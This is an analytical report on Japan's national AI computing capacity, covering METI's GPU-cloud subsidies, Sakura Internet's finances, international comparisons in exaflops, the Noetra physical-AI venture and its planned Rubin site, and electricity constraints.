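- Highreso specialises in cheap sites outside the big cities, including closed schools. Highreso (2026) lists new data centres in Takamatsu in December 2024, Genkai in August 2025 and Ayagawa in March 2026.

Adding SoftBank's Blackwell GPUs and Sakura's later purchases to METI's figure of 9.8 exaflops gives roughly 23 exaflops in early 2026. The true total could be lower if METI had already counted some of SoftBank's chips, or higher once other companies' additions are included. Meeting the target would require about 37 more exaflops in two years, or about 16,000 B200s, which would cost about 200 billion yen at the price Sakura paid.

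Sakura's plan runs on a longer schedule than METI's target. By March 2026 it had spent 52.1 billion yen of a planned 113 billion. The state is to contribute up to 57.5 billion yen of the planned total. Excluding the 2,000 H100s from its first plan, Sakura had installed about 5.3 exaflops of the at least 13 implied by the 2024 award. The 113 billion yen covers investment up to fiscal 2030, so Sakura could keep to its budget and still deliver part of the capacity after March 2028.

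### GENIAC pays the customers

METI also subsidises demand for computing power through its GENIAC programme for model developers. The first round ran from February to August 2024. METI bought computing power in bulk from Google and later from Microsoft, then paid the full cost for start-ups and smaller companies and half the cost for large ones. It budgeted 9.45 billion yen for this.

So the ministry was buying from foreign clouds in the same months that it warned against depending on them. Domestic clouds were still installing their machines, so it had little choice if developers were to start at once. Sakura did not have its first 2,000 or so H100s generating revenue until August 2024, as the first round ended.

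From the second round, which began in October 2024, developers could choose any provider. METI cut its share for smaller companies to two thirds and also began paying for data preparation. The first three rounds supported 53 projects. According to 秋元, the results include a 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in Japanese.

The fourth round covers six months from late July 2026. Under METI's rules for computing costs, developers must arrange their own computing power and cannot buy it from national research institutes or universities, which appears to rule out ABCI. They may use a foreign cloud, and they can allow for exchange-rate movements in their budgets, which mostly matters to those who pay in dollars.

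GENIAC money supports the subsidised clouds only when a developer picks one. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, picked Sakura Internet's for its fourth-round project, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. METI is therefore paying up to half the cost of Sakura Internet's machine and part of Sakana AI's rent.

### Sakura's surplus and recovery

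Sakura reports its GPU sales separately, so its results are the best evidence of whether there is demand for the subsidised GPUs. It was a modest-sized web-hosting company before the AI boom and had 1,135 employees in March 2026.

At first Sakura Internet could not buy GPUs fast enough. Its *2025年3月期第２四半期 決算説明資料* (2024) reports that orders were strong and that the company brought forward part of its second investment plan. It ordered 840 H100s and the 1,072 H200s within a month, partly to meet demand until the B200s arrived. In the year to March 2025 it made a record operating profit of 4.1 billion yen, and its *SAKURA no REPORT 2025* (2025) attributes 6.3 billion yen of sales to the GPU cloud. The same report warns that competition was growing quickly and that H200s and B200s had become easier to obtain. The easier supply helped customers renting GPUs but was a problem for Sakura, which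 had just bought thousands of them.

| Quarter | GPU infrastructure sales (billion yen) | Company operating profit (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.36 | −0.46 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.46 | −0.46 |
| October–December 2025 | 1.82 | −0.20 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.51 | 0.71 |

Sakura Internet's GPU sales halved in a single quarter after a large contract ended. Its *第27期中間報告書* (2025) reports that GPU sales rose 25.9% in the half-year to September 2025, but they rose only because sales had been so low at the start of the previous year. Sakura made an operating loss of 920 million yen in that half-year, which it attributed to investing ahead of demand rather than to any structural weakness.

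Sakura Internet's *2026年3月期期末 決算説明資料* (2026) reports a full-year loss of 403 million yen from its main business. After interest and other items outside that business, the company made a profit of 105 million yen, but only because those items included 617 million yen in subsidies from the cloud programme.

On 11 April 2025, KDDI, Sakura and Highreso agreed to explore using each other's GPUs and referring customers to each other (Sakura Internet, 2025). A customer with a trillion-parameter model could use KDDI's GB200s, for example, while one with a small budget could go to Highreso. The companies presented the agreement as a response to rapidly rising demand, but Sakura's GPU sales halved that quarter. Sharing helps when one company is full and another has room, or when a customer needs a different chip, but it can't help much if all of them have spare GPUs. In October 2025 Sakura also set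 up the Japan GPU Alliance, through which partners resell each other's capacity.

Large contracts rescued Sakura in 2026. The most detailed independent account is by 茶山 (2026), in *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地*. In October 2025, Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, had said B200s were hard to sell because few customers needed that much performance at once. Then in February 2026, a large Japanese company, which Sakura has not named, contracted to use the newest 1,100 or so until March 2028. Someone close to Sakura told 茶山 that the company had barely survived. A national institution placed an order worth about 3.8 billion yen in April, and the National Institute of Informatics placed one worth about 2.5 billion yen in May. Tanaka said every GPU was in use by late July.

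The recovery therefore depends on a few customers, and the state is one of the largest. The two public orders total 6.3 billion yen, about a third of the 18.4 billion yen in GPU sales that Sakura forecast in April for the year to March 2027. Averaged over all of its roughly 5,400 GPUs, the forecast works out to about 390 yen per GPU-hour. Renting a whole node on ABCI cost 206 yen per GPU-hour at the 2024 list price, though Sakura's average includes the faster B200s.

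METI measures progress in installed exaflops, so an unrented GPU counts towards the 60 exaflops as much as one in constant use. Installed capacity grew throughout 2025 even as Sakura struggled to rent out what it had. Occupancy at the other recipients is harder to judge. Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* covers the half-year to September 2026, but the 37% includes much more than GPU rental.

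Sakura changed its plans because its machines were full. In April 2026 it was undecided about buying another generation of GPUs and planned to focus on keeping its existing ones in use. In the quarter to June it made an operating profit of 1.23 billion yen on sales of 11.1 billion, according to Quartr's *SAKURA Internet (3778) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). On 28 July its board approved spending about 26 billion yen on related equipment and servers with Rubin, NVIDIA's next chip, according to Eastmoney's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施 引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026). Sakura expects to borrow most of the money and to receive the servers in January 2027, two months before the two public contracts end.

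## Japan's AI computing capacity compared with other countries

The machines covered so far provide roughly 39 exaflops of dense half-precision compute. The subsidised clouds account for about 23 of those, ABCI 3.0 for 6.2, RIKEN's two new NVIDIA machines for 5.4, and Fugaku and ABCI-Q for about 2.1 each. The total for all machines in the country is higher, because this sum leaves out foreign companies' data centres, university machines and the GPUs that Japanese firms bought without METI's help.

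### Four meanings of national capacity

"Japan's AI computing capacity" can mean computing power that is located in Japan, that Japanese companies or the state own, that Japanese developers can use, or that would keep working if foreign suppliers withdrew. Location determines which country's courts have jurisdiction over a machine and which power grid it relies on, while ownership determines who sets the prices and keeps the profit. A start-up mostly cares whether it can rent the machine, but a carmaker that uses AI to run a factory may care more about whether foreign suppliers could cut it off.

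Microsoft plans to invest roughly $10 billion in Japan, partly using infrastructure owned by Sakura Internet and SoftBank. Those companies' GPUs would stay in Japan if Microsoft left, although customers would have to replace whatever they had built on Microsoft's software. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Japan can serve the same customers just as quickly, but Microsoft could close it, or the American government could order Microsoft to cut customers off.

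SoftBank's American data centres, by contrast, add computing capacity outside Japan. SoftBank Group, the parent of the company that rents out GPUs in Japan, is a partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. According to *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and 'Stargate'* (KIYODO00, 2026), the partners plan to spend $500 billion over four years, starting in Abilene, Texas. Japanese shareholders may profit, but the venture gives Japanese developers nothing they couldn't buy from OpenAI anyway.

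| | In Japan | Japanese-owned | Open to Japanese developers | Usable if foreign suppliers withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless full | Yes, until parts wear out |
| Sakura's own GPU cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until parts wear out |
| Microsoft services on Sakura's GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes | The GPUs, but not Microsoft's software |
| Microsoft's own data centres in Japan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
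| Stargate in Texas | No | Partly | Only as OpenAI's customers | No |

Even the machines that pass all four tests need imported chips to expand. SoftBank (2025) planned to keep some of its Blackwell GPUs for its own group, so only part of those 9 exaflops is available to outside customers.

### Why the TOP500 flatters Japan

Japan had 44 machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026, the second most of any country, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The United States had 162, Germany 41 and China 30. Europe as a whole had about 154. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest ever, so the national totals have probably changed little.

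These counts are a poor guide to AI capacity. A machine needed only 2.66 petaflops to enter the June list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). ABCI could reach that with 61 of its GPUs, or eight of its 766 servers, based on their speed in the same test. A country with many mid-sized university machines therefore does well in these counts. The double-precision test also favours Fugaku.

Entry to the Top500 is also voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* names the Chinese national laboratories and a large centre at the University of Illinois among those that don't submit results. China has reportedly built several exascale machines that it never entered, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. China's count fell from 39 in November 2025 to 30 in June 2026, when its LineShine took first place, so the count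 is a very poor measure of China's computing power.

Companies with the biggest AI clusters also mostly stay out of the ranking, because they don't need it and the test takes chips away from paid work. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centres taking up new hardware. A listed machine may also be out of service: Fugaku was shut down on the day the November edition appeared, as Ziegler (2026) also reported in *Japans Supercomputer Fugaku nach Hackerangriff außer Betrieb*.

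Fugaku and ABCI 3.0 alone provide about 3% of the 18.73 exaflops that all 500 machines reached together in June. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, or about 15,000 exaflops in dense half precision. Japan's 39 exaflops are only about 0.25% of that.

### Other countries in METI's unit

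Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025 (Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026). This estimate assigns computing power by owner, so a Microsoft GPU in Osaka counts as American. Epoch's separate catalogue of GPU clusters sorts them by location. In early 2025, about three quarters of the catalogued performance was in the United States and 15% in China, but the catalogue depends on public reports and covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total.

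No source counts every country in the same way. The table shows the best available figures converted to dense half-precision performance, mostly by multiplying the number of chips by NVIDIA's rating for each chip.

| | Installed (exaflops) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 10,500 | Five large companies' chips worldwide, end of 2025 |
| China | 788 | Official national total, mid-2025 |
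| Japan | about 39 | Subsidised clouds and main public machines, 2026 |
| European Union | about 24 | JUPITER, its largest public machine, alone |
| South Korea | about 8 | Its largest public machine alone |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | Isambard-AI, its largest public machine, alone |

The last three rows leave out commercial clouds, so they can't be compared with Japan's total. A fairer comparison is with ABCI 3.0, Japan's main public AI machine, which has 6.2 exaflops. It is slightly larger than Britain's equivalent, somewhat smaller than South Korea's and about a quarter the size of the EU's. China's official total is in the same 16-bit unit as METI's, but it includes many local-government sites, and the Chinese ministry doesn't publish how busy they are. The United States is so far ahead that these problems don't change the comparison. In 2025 the American company xAI already had about 200,000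 GPUs at one site in Memphis, or about 200 exaflops, which is five times Japan's total.

The official figure of 21 exaflops for Britain's Isambard-AI assumes 8-bit arithmetic and sparse computation, so it is four times the figure in the table. The British government plans to expand the capacity of its public research machines to 420 exaflops by 2030. If that target uses the same measure, it is equivalent to about 105 exaflops in METI's unit.

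South Korea has larger plans than Japan. In October 2025 NVIDIA agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four corporate groups. If each ran at the speed of a B200, they would provide about 585 exaflops, including about 113 from the government's 50,000 GPUs. The European Commission wants "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, or about 225 exaflops per site on the same assumption. Japan's METI target is 60 exaflops by March 2028. The largest AI project the Japanese government has ever funded comes between that date and FugakuNEXT, which should add about 150 exaflops around 2030.

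### Noetra

Noetra is a new Tokyo company that builds AI models for robots and other machines, a field its backers call "physical AI". On 30 June 2026, NEDO selected a joint proposal from Noetra and AIST. The state will pay 387.3 billion yen in the current fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. The first year's funding is more than three times what METI promised the six cloud companies in 2024.

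NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Noetra began full-scale research in July and has 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The others include the robot maker Fanuc, Nippon Steel, three big banks, and two rival developers of AI models, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Much of the research staff is on loan from these investors and AIST.

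Noetra wants to start with a model for language and reasoning in fiscal 2026, then produce one that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030 it aims for a model that understands space and the physical properties of objects, which a robot needs in order to judge, for instance, how hard to grip something.

Noetra will build a site with about 27,500 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs. It plans to start construction in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) says the site will have a capacity of 140 megawatts and use NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, so it will need about 382 racks. The site will be in Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

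Neither Noetra nor NVIDIA gave a speed in METI's unit, but NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at about 4 petaflops in dense half precision, so 27,500 of them make about 110 exaflops. SoftBank's sustainability page, *Delivering Next-generation Social Infrastructure to Support a Society that Coexists with AI*, lists a 140-megawatt data centre in Sakai with a target of 110 exaflops. The page doesn't mention Noetra, but the match in place, power and speed makes it very likely that SoftBank is preparing the building for Noetra's machine. SoftBank's date for the data centre, fiscal 2027, also fits, since the building has to open before the GPUs can run.

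At 110 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, the site would have about 18 times the computing power of ABCI 3.0. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives "at least 30 times", but that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's advantage is greater. NVIDIA rates the Rubin chip at 17.5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, whereas older chips were twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. By NVIDIA's ratings, the site would have about 40 times the 8-bit computing power of ABCI 3.0.

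The machine's price has not been published, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. Sakura paid about 12 million yen for each B200 with related equipment. At that price, 27,500 GPUs would cost about 340 billion yen, close to the first year's subsidy, and Rubin GPUs are newer and probably more expensive. IDC also thinks most of the first year's money will go into infrastructure.

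Noetra will rent computing capacity from Japan-based providers until June 2028. This should help the subsidised clouds, perhaps SoftBank most. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, has promised to support Noetra with AI infrastructure, and Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank. SoftBank may therefore be a leading shareholder in Noetra as well as its supplier and landlord. METI will need to check the prices closely, since most of the money is public.

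### One developer or many

Supporters of Noetra first argue that depending on foreign AI is risky. Tamba, quoted by Asia Times, gives the example of a factory whose production line is controlled by a foreign AI model. The factory could stop if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the model. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, similarly calls renting such AI from American laboratories a "national-security exposure". NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, adds that Japanese developers of specialised models mostly build on foreign ones, which makes the future supply of those models uncertain and adds to the digital deficit.

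The production-line example is weaker than it sounds. A factory can download a foreign model whose developer has released the weights (its trained parameters) and run it on a server in Japan, where nobody abroad could switch it off. A country that trains its own model gains control over the training data and later versions, along with people who know how to do the work. Those are good reasons for doing so, but they concern the next ten years more than a sudden cut-off.

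A better argument for putting so much money in one place is that a very large training run needs all its GPUs on one fast network. GENIAC's support, spread over dozens of projects, could not pay for such a run. Experienced staff are also scarce. IDC considers the technical side sound, noting that the person who led SoftBank's Sarashina model now manages Noetra and that the head of Preferred Networks leads the joint research.

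This also means rivals are now working on the same model. Asia Times finds it reassuring that Japan has other serious developers, and names Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, but both have since appeared on Noetra's list of investors. They still sell their own models, but if Noetra chooses a bad design, fewer independent teams will be trying something else.

IDC is mainly worried about Noetra's investors. Noetra needs their factory data, but each company regards its data as secret, and some of them compete directly. Investors that do share data may demand a model suited to their own products, and the result could be "optimal for no one". The first test will be whether Noetra can limit the scope of its first model.

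IDC says Japan is giving up control over the hardware while trying to keep control of its data and models. It rejects both the praise for an all-Japanese achievement and the complaint about dependence on one vendor. IDC's description is fair, but the dependence goes beyond GPUs. NVIDIA will also supply the processors and network, and it plans to offer its own robot software and open models alongside Noetra's. Developers who build on the whole package will find it harder to leave NVIDIA later.

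NEDO says the project will publish Noetra's weights within Japan while the project is still running, which will benefit more developers than a closed model would. Those developers won't get access to the machine, so a start-up that wants to train a different model will still need ABCI, a commercial cloud or GENIAC.

Tamba has called the venture a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). The timetable seems slow for something so urgent, since Sakura expects its first Rubin servers in January 2027, 17 months before Noetra's site opens, and NVIDIA plans to be selling newer chips by mid-2028.

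### What 110 exaflops could train

A recent disclosure makes it easier to judge what such a machine is good for. Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

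With the same rule for training time as before, and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would take:

| Machine | Peak (exaflops) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6.22 | 465 |
| SoftBank's Blackwell GPUs | about 9 | about 320 |
| Noetra's site, 16-bit | 110 | 26 |
| Noetra's site, 8-bit | about 480 | 6 |

The 8-bit result is optimistic, because some steps still need higher precision and faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data. Even so, a site of this size could train a model in about a month using as much computing power as most of 2026's Claude models needed. ABCI 3.0 would need 15 months for the same training run, even if it served no other users.

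Noetra could train a substantial model before 2028. Six months on all of SoftBank's Blackwell GPUs would provide nearly 6 × 10^25 operations in half precision, over half the yardstick, though all the GPUs would have to be available.

The yardstick includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but it covers only "most" models, which may exclude the largest. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the next large one might take 1.5 × 10^27. Noetra's site would need 79 days to train the first and 13 months to train the second. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a machine able to train most models of 2026 could struggle with the leading ones of 2028.

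Computing power alone also doesn't give a developer Anthropic's methods. Two developers can each use 10^26 operations and get very different models, depending on their data and how efficiently they train. Finding better methods takes experiments, which also use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and only a small part for the final training of models it released. If Noetra used a quarter of its machine for final training runs, 10^26 operations would take about 105 days instead of 26.

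Serving users also takes up some of the computing capacity. A robot that sends camera images to a central model needs answers within a fraction of a second, all day, so GPUs have to be kept available for it. Noetra can avoid some of this demand by letting companies run the published weights themselves, which would move it to commercial clouds and factory servers.

### Electricity and the grid

If Noetra's site ran at its full 140 megawatts all year, it would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours, roughly a thousandth of Japan's electricity. At 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about 25 billion yen a year. The site has 5 kilowatts of capacity per GPU, compared with 1 kilowatt at ABCI. Noetra's Rubin GPUs draw more power than ABCI's H200s, but not five times as much, so the site probably has room for more GPUs.

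Japan can generate that much power, but delivering it to a single site is harder. A data centre takes about two years to build, while a new substation and high-voltage line can take five to ten years in crowded areas such as Inzai, the main cluster of data centres east of Tokyo. The International Energy Agency expected in 2025 that data centres would account for more than half of the growth in Japan's electricity demand up to 2030, so the queue for grid connections is unlikely to shorten by itself.

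Access to power explains much of where Japan's AI data centres are located. SoftBank and KDDI took over parts of the former Sharp factory in Sakai, which already had a large power supply. SoftBank is also preparing a 50-megawatt data centre in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, for fiscal 2026. Hokkaido has plenty of wind and land but limited cable capacity to the main island, so it makes sense to use the power there. The government encourages such choices by planning power lines and data networks together, and grid companies publish maps of places where large users can connect quickly.

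METI's current target of 60 exaflops would put little strain on the grid. At ABCI's ratio of about one exaflops per megawatt, it would need about 60 megawatts, spread over several sites. Stargate's Abilene site, one of the largest in America, is to have about 1.2 gigawatts, more than eight times Noetra's capacity and more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Few places in Japan could connect a site of that size this decade, even if METI could fund it and NVIDIA could supply the chips.
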